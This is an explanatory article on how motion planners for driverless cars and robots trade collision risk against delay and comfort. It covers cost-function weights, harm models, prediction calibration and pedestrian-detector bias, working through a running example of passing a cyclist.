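# How motion planners for cars and robots trade safety against other goals, and one person's risk against another's

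## What a motion planner does and where its value choices lie

A motion planner is the software that repeatedly chooses the path and speed a vehicle or robot will follow over the next few seconds. Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and factory robot arms all need one. A typical planner compares many possible movements, discards those that break a set limit, scores the rest and carries out the one with the best score. Progress and a smooth ride improve the score, and danger worsens it. The limits and scoring weights therefore determine how much danger the machine accepts in return for speed or comfort, and whether that danger falls on a passenger, another driver or a pedestrian.

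Engineers mostly choose these numbers to make the machine move well. Since about 2014, a small literature in ethics and engineering has also treated the choice as a moral one, because of how the planner works.

### The planning loop

Most automated cars split driving into a chain of modules. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, describes the usual order. Perception software turns sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, including lanes, parked cars and cyclists. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses both to choose the car's motion, and control software converts that choice into steering and braking. Engineers call the car the planner controls the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from surrounding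 traffic.

A motion planner outputs a trajectory, which is a path plus the speed at each point along it. Two trajectories can follow the same path but differ considerably in danger because their speeds differ. To find a good trajectory, many planners first generate a large set of candidates. A common method varies the car's final sideways distance from a reference line, its final speed and the time it takes to reach them. Each combination gives one candidate.

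Planners also limit which trajectories they can choose, using hard constraints and risk thresholds. A hard constraint is a condition that every trajectory must meet, such as that the tyres can hold the curve or that the car doesn't run into an obstacle. A risk threshold is a limit on risk, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. The planner either rules out trajectories above the threshold or keeps them as a last resort, because a moving car has to do something even when every option is bad. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) considers trajectories above the threshold only when no candidate within it remains, and then scores them on risk alone.

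A cost function ranks the candidates that survive. It is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and the planner takes the lowest. Most cost functions are weighted sums:

J(u) = w₁J₁(u) + w₂J₂(u) + … + wₙJₙ(u)

Here u is the trajectory, each J is a cost term such as harsh acceleration, distance from the lane centre, lost speed or collision risk, and each w is the weight by which the planner multiplies that term before adding it to the others. The planner can accept an increase in one term if the others fall enough to lower the total, but it must reject any trajectory that violates a hard constraint.

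The car follows the first moments of the chosen trajectory. By then the cyclist has moved and the sensors have new readings, so the planner starts again, repeating the process several times a second throughout the trip.

### Eight seconds behind a cyclist

Suppose the ego vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. It can stay behind and lose 8 seconds, or pass now with a small chance of a collision. Passing would save the passenger time, but nearly all the harm from a collision would fall on the cyclist, because cyclists are vulnerable road users, people without a vehicle body around them.

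Some of the planner's candidate trajectories stay behind the cyclist and others swing out to pass. If they are otherwise alike, passing has a lower delay cost and a higher risk cost, and the planner passes whenever the reduction in delay cost is larger than the increase in risk cost. The weights on these costs therefore determine the most danger to the cyclist that the planner allows in order to save 8 seconds, though nobody may ever have written that limit down.

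The other settings also affect whether the car passes the cyclist. If the cost function penalises braking heavily, the planner is more likely to pass than to slow to the cyclist's speed. If the prediction software assumes that cyclists ride in a straight line, the estimated chance of a collision falls and the car passes in places where it would otherwise have waited. A wide minimum gap rules out the closest passes. A hard constraint against crossing the centre line may rule out all of them, which amounts to treating the 8 seconds as worth no danger at all. No planner can do that everywhere. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that driving requires accepting some risk of collision, and that a machine that accepts none stops moving, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

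Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a version of this case to 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. A passenger needs to reach a meeting on time. The cyclist rides at half the car's speed, the opposite lane is empty, and a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. Only one specialist, whose field was the law of automated vehicles, said outright that the car should stay behind. Several others thought it should pass, because a queue behind a slow car creates dangers of its own and a car close behind puts stress on the cyclist. Both sides appealed to safety, but their reasons don't settle how much safety to trade for other goals. A specialist can favour passing "if it is safe" without saying how safe, but a planner needs some number that settles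 this before it can run.

### Why the choices stay buried

Settings like these are usually stored in a parameter file among many others that have no moral significance, and no line in the file is labeled as the value of a cyclist's safety.

The weights would also mean little by themselves, because they have no natural units. A typical speed term squares the gap between desired and actual speed and adds it up over the trajectory. A typical comfort term does the same with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The results have different physical units, so the weights have to put them on a common scale. The passenger's 8 seconds may never appear in the sum as seconds. Multiplying every weight by ten also leaves the planner's choice of trajectory unchanged, because only the ratios between weights matter. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model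 responds to a user's request by setting the weights of a car's planner as whole numbers from 0 to 10. It is instructed to explain each change in simple terms, without mentioning weights or cost. Simple explanations make sense for the user, but the prescribed answer has no field for how much danger the change adds, or for whom.

Road authorities, by contrast, state the dollar values they place on safety and time. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of one person's travel time at $13.30. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) cites these figures as possible inputs for a car's decisions. At those rates, saving one person 8 seconds is worth about three cents, the same as avoiding a roughly three-in-a-billion chance of death. Because the values are stated, people can dispute them.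 Goodall cautions that such figures treat all lives alike and disregard who is at risk and who benefits, which is the main issue in the case of the cyclist and the passenger.

Tuning makes the choice even harder to see. The traditional method is to adjust the weights by hand and then keep them fixed, according to *Motion planning for off-road autonomous driving based on human-like cognition* (2024). An engineer runs the car or a simulation, sees it hesitate or lurch, changes a number and repeats this until the driving looks right. Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024), in *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, say that this takes considerable manual effort, and they automate part of it. Their method searches for the settings that bring the car's behaviour closest to recordings of expert drivers, and they apply it to the weights of a planner for sideways movement. If those drivers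 leave cyclists too little room, the fitted weights can reproduce the habit, because the method measures only how closely the car matches the recordings and doesn't check whether the room was enough.

The consequences are also hard to see from inside one car. If a manoeuvre ends in a collision once in a million attempts, nearly everyone who rides through it will notice nothing wrong, but a fleet that performs it ten million times will average about ten collisions. Suryana and colleagues observe that human drivers make such trade-offs case by case, whereas automated vehicles encode them systematically across all vehicles. Goodall argues that once software fixes how much room a car gives a pedestrian, any imbalance in crash risk leads to a corresponding number of actual crashes.

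### From trolley problems to the ethics of risk

Public debate about driverless cars and ethics started from a much starker case, the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

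Early engineering work also concentrated on crashes. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Goodall concluded that automated vehicles would almost certainly crash, that some of their decisions beforehand would have a moral component, and that there was no obvious way to put complex human morals into software. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014), Goodall looked beyond crashes to driving in general. Driving always carries some risk, and a computer driving the car will probably decide how much of it to allow, for its own passengers and for other people.

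Goodall made the full case for moving beyond trolley problems in the 2016 paper. In a trolley problem, someone who knows all the relevant facts chooses between two options with certain results, whereas a car has many options and limited information. Goodall imagines a car that estimates a 90% probability that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% probability that its blind spot is clear. The car must decide whether to change lanes. A crash is not inevitable, and most such situations end without one, but the decision still shifts risk from one person to another, as do the car's routine choices of lane position and following distance.

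Goodall's alternative was risk management: list what could go wrong with each option, multiply how bad each outcome is by how likely it is, and compare the totals. A patent awarded to Google in 2015 already worked this way. In its example a car waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. The patent lists the possible costs of moving, among them these:

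| Possible cost of moving left | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being struck by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Losing the camera's present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The magnitudes are only examples, as Goodall notes, and may never have guided a real car. They still show how a cost table commits its makers to specific trade-offs, which anyone can then dispute. Here, one struck pedestrian counts as much as 2,000 spoiled right turns, and a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting somebody counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of a worse camera view.

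*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) applies a statistical version of the trolley problem to this setting. As *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) explains it, a car drives between a cyclist and a truck. Moving towards the truck increases the risk to the people in the car, while moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist. The car never selects a victim, but over many miles its usual position in the lane helps determine how many cyclists and how many passengers get hurt.

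Google patented a lane-positioning method in 2014, and two accounts of it differ on its purpose. Goodall describes a car that keeps farther from a large truck and closer to a small car to maximize overall safety, which transfers risk to the small car's driver without anyone's consent. Geisslinger and colleagues describe the same patent as a way for the car to reduce its own risk. The same sideways shift can serve either purpose, so one cannot tell from the movement alone whose safety the designers had in mind.

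The bull bar in the title is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle. Studies found that bull bars increase the danger to people outside the vehicle, so the European Union prohibited them. A planner's weights can also shift risk onto people outside the vehicle, but they are less visible to a regulator than a bull bar. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore expect planners' decision-making to be much harder to regulate.

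This way of thinking belongs to the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Trolley cases are still useful here, and Goodall uses them as a stress test. If a car that always minimised total harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would aim for the one with the helmet, and many people would call that unfair. Other writers, whom Geisslinger reviews in the thesis, regard the ethical debate as a distraction from safety engineering. That objection has some force against improbable dilemmas but less against the cyclist case, because "drive safely" does not specify how long the passenger should wait. Goodall (2019), in *More Than Trolleys*, also expects safety, mobility and legality to conflict in the course of driving.

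### Where a value choice can enter

Value choices first enter a planner through its risk estimate. Someone has to decide which injuries count as harm, how the harm model (the formula that predicts injury from a given collision) rates them, and how far to trust a prediction that the cyclist will ride straight on. The weights then set how much risk, time and comfort count against one another. Hard constraints and risk thresholds limit which trajectories the planner compares. A sharing rule governs how the planner combines different people's risks, for example by adding them up, evening them out or giving priority to whoever stands to suffer most. Planners that learn take some of these choices from the training signal, which may be recorded human driving or a reward function (the score that training pushes the system to maximise). A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed,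 so it also sets how much the 8 seconds behind the cyclist count.

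## Estimating risk: collision probability and harm

A planner needs a numerical estimate of risk to weigh a cyclist's safety against 8 seconds of a passenger's time. For each candidate trajectory, a risk-aware planner calculates the risk to each nearby road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. Geisslinger and colleagues published this calculation for their Munich planner, so readers can inspect its assumptions.

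### From a predicted position to a collision probability

The calculation starts with a forecast of where a road user will go. The neural network that Geisslinger describes takes in up to two seconds of the road user's past positions, the movements of the surrounding traffic and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it predicts the road user's position as a bivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve in two dimensions. The curve peaks at the expected position, and its width shows how far the road user might stray from there.

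The planner then takes one candidate trajectory, places the ego vehicle where it would be at the same moment, and measures how much of the hill lies under the car:

p(u, t) = ∬ f(x, y, t) dx dy, over the area the car would cover

Here u is again the trajectory, t is the moment and f is the hill's height at each point. If 2% of the hill's volume lies under the car, the estimated collision probability at that moment is 2%. Other road users aren't points, so the method uses three hills for each, one for the middle, one for the front and one for the rear.

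To save computing time, the method counts a collision only where the two outlines overlap at a given moment. It leaves out any predicted positions on the far side of the car, even though a pedestrian could reach them only by walking through it. The estimate covers uncertainty about where other people will go, but not errors in detecting people, locating the car or steering it. Some planners account for more kinds of uncertainty. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) presents a planner for robots that also allows for uncertainty about the robot's own position.

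### From a collision to a harm score

The Munich harm model gives each possible collision a score from 0 (no harm to people) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The score is based on factors a car can estimate while driving: the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle between their paths, the point of impact, and whether a person has a vehicle body around them. It leaves out how many people are in another vehicle and what safety equipment they have, because the car's sensors can't determine either.

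The model first computes Δv, the change in a road user's velocity during the crash. For road user A in a collision with B, it is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The m's are masses, the v's are speeds and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction in front divides the change in velocity between them according to mass.

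Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits an 80 kg pedestrian who is crossing at a right angle to it at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace. Then cos α is zero, and the square root is √(1.4² + 10²), or about 10.1 m/s. The pedestrian's Δv is 1,500/1,580 of that, about 9.6 m/s, and the car's is 80/1,580, about 0.5 m/s. The pedestrian's velocity changes about 19 times as much as the car's because the car is about 19 times as heavy.

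A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, then converts Δv into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury rated MAIS3+, meaning that the person's worst injury rates at least 3 ("serious") on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (most extreme). The team estimated the three c's from US crash records in the Crash Report Sampling System, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. At the same Δv, the unprotected person gets the higher harm score.

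Risk at a given moment is then p × H. For example, if the curve gave the pedestrian a harm of 0.3 and the collision probability were 1 in 10,000, her risk would be 0.00003. The people in the car would have the same collision probability but a much lower harm.

Their estimated harm would still be slightly above zero, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. Geisslinger considers this error unimportant, since no collision happens at a Δv of exactly zero. But hitting a pedestrian gives the car a Δv of only 0.5 m/s, close to where the curve is least accurate. The planner may therefore slightly overestimate the risk to its own passengers.

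Geisslinger justifies the model partly by kinetic energy, which earlier studies found to be a robust indicator of harm. But a score based directly on the car's energy would behave differently from one based on Δv. At 10 m/s the car carries 75,000 joules. A car twice as heavy carries twice as much, yet the pedestrian's Δv rises by less than 3%, because even the lighter car far outweighs her. An energy score would therefore make heavy vehicles keep much larger margins around pedestrians than light ones, while a Δv score would treat them almost the same. Doubling the car's speed quadruples its energy but only about doubles her Δv. A planner could instead use the energy absorbed in the crash, about 3,900 joules if car and pedestrian end up moving together. But that is a single figure for the whole collision, and comparing people's risks requires a separate figure for each person.

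The same two parties can also collide in several ways, and a planner must decide which to score. Hruschka's *Method for determining a trajectory*, a patent based on a 2021 German filing, computes severity for the single most probable impact, which is fast enough for emergency manoeuvres. If a glancing blow is most likely but a head-on crash is also possible, the basic method scores only the glancing blow, although the patent includes an option to use a range of severities. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) averages severity over all the ways the two vehicles could collide, weighted by probability. This takes more computation but keeps rare, severe crashes in the estimate.

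### What the harm score leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoided judging whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. MAIS3+ groups both with serious injuries from which people recover. Treating these outcomes alike is still a judgement, and it affects how the planner behaves. Once a serious injury is almost certain, hitting someone even faster adds almost nothing to the harm score, although it makes death more likely. Braking therefore lowers the score very little if the impact speed stays in that range. Minor and moderate injuries fall below the cut-off and don't count as harm.

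The model also counts damage to property as zero, in line with ethics guidelines and laws that put people before things. It counts harm to animals as zero too, because its scale covers only people. A planner that relied on this model alone would assign no risk to hitting a dog, apart from any danger to people.

The model leaves out age and sex because the same guidelines prohibit discrimination based on them. But older people are more easily seriously injured, so a curve that averages over everyone underestimates the harm to an 80-year-old pedestrian and overestimates it for a 25-year-old. Including age would give the older pedestrian more room, but the car would then treat people differently according to how old they look. The Munich team chose to apply the same formula to everyone, although this protects people unequally.

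Geisslinger made a similar choice about drivers and passengers. In the crash data, a hit on the driver's side was worse than the same hit on the passenger side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger seat is often empty. A planner using the raw curve would slightly favor collisions on the passenger side, even with a passenger there. Geisslinger therefore made the curve symmetrical, giving up some statistical accuracy to treat the two seats alike.

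### From many moments to one number

So far each person has a separate risk for every moment of the trajectory. To compare trajectories, the Munich planner keeps only the highest of these values:

R(u) = max over t of p(u, t) × H(u, t)

Geisslinger doesn't add up the collision probabilities at successive moments because they aren't independent. If a cyclist swerves, that affects many consecutive moments, and a sum would count the same swerve repeatedly. Taking the peak instead ignores how long the danger lasts. Suppose one trajectory passes the cyclist in half a second and another stays alongside for a second and a half, and both have the same peak risk. Under the peak rule they are equally dangerous, while a sum makes the slower pass three times as risky. The peak is more accurate if the only doubt is whether the cyclist is already drifting left, but the sum is more accurate if each moment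 brings a new chance of a wobble. Geisslinger calls the peak an approximation and says that the neural network's output gives no way to correct it.

Tolksdorf and colleagues estimate risk from other road users' perspective as well. They add up the risks over the planning horizon, the stretch of time that the planner looks ahead, and multiply each risk by a discount factor that the designer can choose. A steep discount gives most of the weight to risks in the next few moments, so setting it is also a value choice.

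The risk estimate counts any danger beyond the planning horizon as zero. The Munich planner's horizon is 2.0 seconds, or 20 metres at 10 m/s. Preliminary experiments with longer horizons took more computing time and showed no significant improvement. Overtaking a cyclist can easily take four seconds, so when the car pulls out, the estimate leaves out whatever might happen as it pulls back in. A later round of planning will cover that part, but by then the car is already beside the cyclist and has fewer ways to avoid a crash.

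Other groups adopt such choices when they reuse the formulas. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (Wei and Wang, 2024) uses both the Munich harm formula and the peak rule in a model that predicts and adjusts vehicles' trajectories. The page for the public Munich code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, credits a bachelor's thesis on harm prediction, so part of the definition of harm in these systems seems to come from a student project.

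### How overconfident predictions make a planner bolder

Every risk figure depends on how widely the predictor spreads probability over possible future positions. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events occur, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. An overconfident predictor makes the spread too narrow, which can change the car's driving as much as changing the planner's weights would.

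Suppose the planner considers leaving one metre between the car and a cyclist, and the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The probability that the cyclist strays more than a metre towards the car is about 2.3%. If the predictor wrongly gives a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the estimate falls to about 0.003%, roughly 700 times lower. The planner could then let the car pass at half a metre and still compute the original 2.3%, halving the cyclist's room without any change to the weight on the cyclist's safety. The same error weakens any limit on estimated risk, because a dangerous trajectory can now stay within it.

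*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) traces the problem to the way engineers usually train these networks. The standard training score, negative log-likelihood, rewards the network for assigning high probability to the place where the person went. One part of the score favours a narrow hill and another favours a wide one, so training can make the hill too narrow or too wide. Geisslinger's network is also trained on this score. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced it with one that compares the predicted spread with the actual errors, so that a region meant to contain 95% of outcomes contains about 95%. On recordings of pedestrians, this made the predicted confidence levels more reliable, and a simulated robot crossing the recorded crowds planned better with them.

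*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) gives a single example, at a junction, of how a predictor's calibration can affect a planner. The researchers ran the same planner with two predictors. With the poorly calibrated one, the planner did not account for the risk that a nearby road user might turn right, and its motion was jerky. With the better calibrated one, it changed course to avoid the places where that road user was likely to go.

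Predictors can also spread the probability of a person's position too widely, which may make a robot freeze. Serfling and colleagues note that in several studies of planners with a limit on collision probability, collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed, so the robots were overcautious. But an extremely wide spread can lower the estimated collision probability and let the planner take more risk, an effect they call probability dilution. If a car two metres wide heads straight for a pedestrian's expected position and the sideways standard deviation is 0.5 metres, about 95% of the probability lies within the car's width. With a standard deviation of 20 metres, only 4% does, so a very uncertain prediction can make driving at the pedestrian look fairly safe.

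Serfling and colleagues say researchers seldom check planners for such errors and usually count collisions or completed trips instead. They propose measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a collision counted as 1 and no collision as 0.

### When the sensors miss some people more than others

The Munich planner assigns a risk to every road user that the car has detected. Someone the car hasn't detected has no predicted position, so the planner's estimate of her collision probability is zero on every trajectory. Giving extra weight to vulnerable road users can't help her, because the weight multiplies a risk of zero. If detection works worse for some groups, those groups face more danger even from a planner whose formulas treat everyone alike.

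In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found such a difference for children. They ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, in which people had labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and sex. One dataset also had labels for skin tone. The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

| Comparison | Missed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
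| Age | Children 43.9% | Adults 23.8% |
| Sex, all images | Female 21.5% | Male 20.3% |
| Sex, at night | Female 36.6% | Male 33.2% |
| Skin tone | Dark 29.7% | Light 30.2% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The labelled images contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but the gap appeared in all four datasets. Li and colleagues think size may explain it, since children take up less of the image and detectors struggle with small objects. The gap persisted in more accurate detectors. Cascade R-CNN, one of the best, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, a larger ratio than the average detector's. Differences by sex and skin tone were not significant overall, though six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often at night.

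The detectors missed 44% of children in single images, but a car takes many images a second and may also have radar or laser sensors, so it may notice a child missed in one image. If each miss were independent of the last, five in a row would happen with only 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults, which is a much larger ratio between the groups than for single images. Real misses aren't independent, because a small or half-hidden child stays small or half-hidden for a while. The study is therefore good evidence that children are at a disadvantage, but it can't show how many extra collisions would result.

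Detectors also miss pedestrians more often in some postures than in others. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities and found that they missed 22.5% on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking pose. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for those facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for those facing away. A person seen from the side is often crossing the road, so the detectors did worse with people who were likely to be in the car's path. The miss rate rose most, by about 21 points, when an obstacle such as a parked car hid a hip, knee or ankle. Pedestrians who appeared large in the image showed the same pattern, so size alone doesn't explain it.

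The number of pedestrians a detector misses also depends on the confidence score below which engineers set the software to discard a detection. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75, the miss rate of YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, rose from 20% to 62%. A high cut-off gives passengers a smoother ride because the car brakes less often for shadows and posters, but it puts pedestrians at greater risk. This choice resembles the trade-off between comfort and safety in the cost function, but engineers make it in the perception software, before the planner has computed any risk.

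For some groups, there is little data for measuring how well detectors work. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) point out in *PMMA* that widely used driving datasets, including those from Waymo and nuScenes, don't distinguish people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes from other pedestrians. An evaluation on those labels can't show whether a detector misses wheelchair users more often. Liu and colleagues made a dataset of more than 28,000 images that labels these groups, but they filmed graduate students using the equipment in a car park, from a camera on a four-metre pole. The dataset can help engineers build and test detectors, though it doesn't show how well a car on the street detects people who use these aids every day.

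A car that has observed a pedestrian only briefly may be unsure where she is going, or even whether anyone is there, and may then brake or swerve wrongly (Tolksdorf, 2026). If detectors often miss members of a group at first, the predictor would also have shorter records of their movements to work with. A network trained mainly on people on foot may also misjudge how quickly a wheelchair user can turn or stop, even if the car detects the person perfectly. The planner would then leave too little room or too much.

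## Weights and priority orders: what the planner gives up for what

Once a planner has estimated the risk of each trajectory, it has to compare that risk with the time and comfort the trajectory offers. Many planners do this with the kind of weighted sum introduced earlier, here with three terms:

J(u) = w_R R(u) + w_T T(u) + w_C C(u)

Some planners use a weighted sum of risk (R), delay in seconds (T) and discomfort (C). Others use a priority order, a ranking of goals in which a lower goal counts only when the higher ones are tied or satisfied. In a strict ranking with safety at the top, saving time can't make up for extra danger, whereas in a weighted sum it can.

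### The exchange rate between danger and delay

Switching from one trajectory to another changes the total cost by

w_R ΔR + w_T ΔT + w_C ΔC

where each Δ is the difference between the two trajectories. The planner is indifferent when the weighted changes cancel. If the trajectories are equally comfortable, that happens when

−ΔT / ΔR = w_R / w_T

The ratio on the right is the number of seconds of delay the planner accepts to avoid one unit of risk.

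Suppose that passing the cyclist carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, so the risk is 0.000005. Suppose also that staying behind carries no risk but delays the car by 8 seconds, with a penalty of 1 per second. Staying behind then has a penalty of 8, and passing has a penalty of 0.000005 × w_R, where w_R is the risk weight. The penalties are equal when w_R is 1.6 million, so the car waits if the weight is higher and passes if it is lower.

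With a risk weight of 100,000, the cost of passing is only 0.5, so the car passes. This weight treats one unit of harm as equal to 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 28 hours. If a fleet made this pass a million times, it would save about 2,200 hours and hit about 10 cyclists, causing 5 units of harm. That is 444 hours saved per unit of harm, and the weight requires only 28. The car would still pass at any collision chance below 1 in 6,250, which is 16 times the original figure.

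Comfort can also count against the cyclist's safety. If the braking needed to stay behind is uncomfortable enough to add 2 to the total cost of waiting, that cost rises to 10, and the risk weight has to reach 2 million before the car waits.

A planner's weights can be compared with the values the US government assigns to safety and time. For analyses with a base year of 2025, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This figure is called the value of a statistical life. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of a million people, for example, would be worth that much.

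Converting that figure into hours of delay requires a dollar value for an hour. The US Department of Transportation (2025) bases its hourly values on income data, which allows it to update them every year. At an illustrative $20 an hour, $14.2 million equals 710,000 hours, or 81 years. The department's 2015 figures, mentioned earlier, give almost the same result, 707,000 hours. A planner that used this rate would have a risk weight of about 2.6 billion and would stay behind the cyclist.

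The comparison is only illustrative, because one unit on the Munich harm scale is a serious injury that is certain to happen, not a death. Even so, passing the cyclist saves just 444 hours per unit of harm, so at the department's rate it would be worthwhile only if a serious injury counted for less than about 1/1,600 of a death.

The department also values time per person, while a planner's time term usually counts the vehicle's seconds, regardless of how many people are inside. By the department's method, delaying a car with four people costs four times as much as delaying a car with one, so the car with four could impose four times as much risk on the cyclist to save the same 8 seconds. An empty car on its way to pick somebody up would have almost no reason to pass the cyclist.

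### How the same weight can set different prices

The calculation was easy because the cost function measured delay in seconds. With the squared speed term described earlier, the same delay can receive different penalties. Suppose the car would like to travel at 10 m/s. It loses 8 seconds if it follows a cyclist at 5 m/s for 16 seconds, or a faster cyclist at 8 m/s for 40 seconds. The squared shortfall adds up to 5² × 16 = 400 behind the slower cyclist and 2² × 40 = 160 behind the faster one. If this term has a weight of 1, passing and waiting have equal total penalties at a risk weight of 80 million for the slower cyclist and 32 million for the faster one. With a risk weight of 50 million, the car would pass only the slower cyclist, imposing a risk on that cyclist that it wouldn't impose on the faster one, although passing either would save the passenger 8 seconds.

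The planning horizon also changes how the planner trades risk against delay. A car that follows a cyclist for two seconds at half the car's desired speed loses one second. If the planner counts the full risk of passing but only the delay within a two-second horizon, the risk weight at which passing and waiting score equally falls from 1.6 million to 200,000. At a weight of 500,000, the car would then wait behind the cyclist, but it would pass if the planner counted the whole delay.

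Engineers often normalise cost terms, rescaling them so that large numbers in one term don't swamp the others. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that this makes tuning much harder, and that weights are easy to misinterpret and depend heavily on the scenario. Suppose a planner divides each term by its largest value among the candidates and gives risk twice the weight of delay. Waiting behind the cyclist then costs 1 and passing costs 2, so the car waits. Now add a reckless candidate that passes with ten times the risk. The planner never chooses it, but dividing by its higher risk cuts the cost of the original pass to 0.2, so the car passes.

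The Munich planner normalises part of its risk cost in another way. In one term, Geisslinger and colleagues divide the sum of everyone's risk by the number of road users, so that the term's size doesn't depend on how many people are nearby. If the car detects 20 road users instead of 2, and the extra 18 are in no danger, the cyclist's risk counts a tenth as much in this term, while the 8-second delay counts as much as before. The planner may therefore pass a cyclist on a busy street in conditions where it would have waited on a quiet one.

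Overlapping terms also distort the trade-off between safety and other goals. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat it as a warning sign if two terms measure the same outcome, and they apply the check to cost functions as well as rewards. A planner that penalises both risk and closeness to obstacles penalises a close pass twice, so danger counts for more than the risk weight implies. A term for staying in the centre of the lane has the opposite effect, because it penalises the car for moving over to give the cyclist room. The planner ignores any outcome that has no term. Knox and colleagues propose using a currency as the common unit, which would at least let readers compare the prices a planner puts on outcomes with those used elsewhere.

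Some sensible options lose under every possible set of weights. Suppose the car could also wait for a wider stretch of road and pass there:

| Option | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 8 seconds | 0 |
| Pass at the wider stretch | 4 seconds | 3 in a million |
| Pass now | 0 seconds | 5 in a million |

Passing at the wider stretch halves the delay of staying behind and is 40% less risky than passing now, so many people might choose it. But with delay weighted at 1 per second, it beats staying behind only if the risk weight is below 1.33 million, and it beats passing now only if the risk weight is above 2 million. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner never chooses it. On a graph of delay against risk, this option lies above the straight line between the other two.

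*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a structural limitation of weighted sums. A planner can avoid it by minimising the largest weighted term instead of the sum. With a risk weight of 1.6 million, the extremes then score 8 each and the compromise scores 4.8, so the planner chooses the compromise. In principle this method can reach any option that no other option beats on every goal, but Razzaq and colleagues say it is hard to predict which trade-off a given set of weights will produce. Setting a limit on risk also works. If the planner minimises delay among trajectories with a risk below 4 in a million, it chooses the wider stretch. Razzaq and colleagues also present a planner for robots that approximates the whole range of best trade-offs, so a person can see them before choosing, but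 it converges more slowly than a search for a single answer.

### Default weights in open-source planners

Several groups publish their planning software, so readers can look in the settings for how much of one goal a planner will give up for another. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, includes a "lattice" planner that generates and scores many candidate trajectories. A blog post, *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* ("Weights of the Lattice Planner algorithm"), reproduces default weights from Apollo's file planning_gflags.cc. The post doesn't include Apollo's version number, and the defaults may have changed since.

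| Cost term | Default weight | Increase that offsets a one-unit fall in travel cost |
|---|---|---|
| Travel along the road | 10 | – |
| Jerk along the road | 1 | 10 |
| Collision along the road | 5 | 2 |
| Sideways offset | 2 | 5 |
| Sideways comfort | 10 | 1 |
| Centripetal acceleration | 1.5 | 6.7 |

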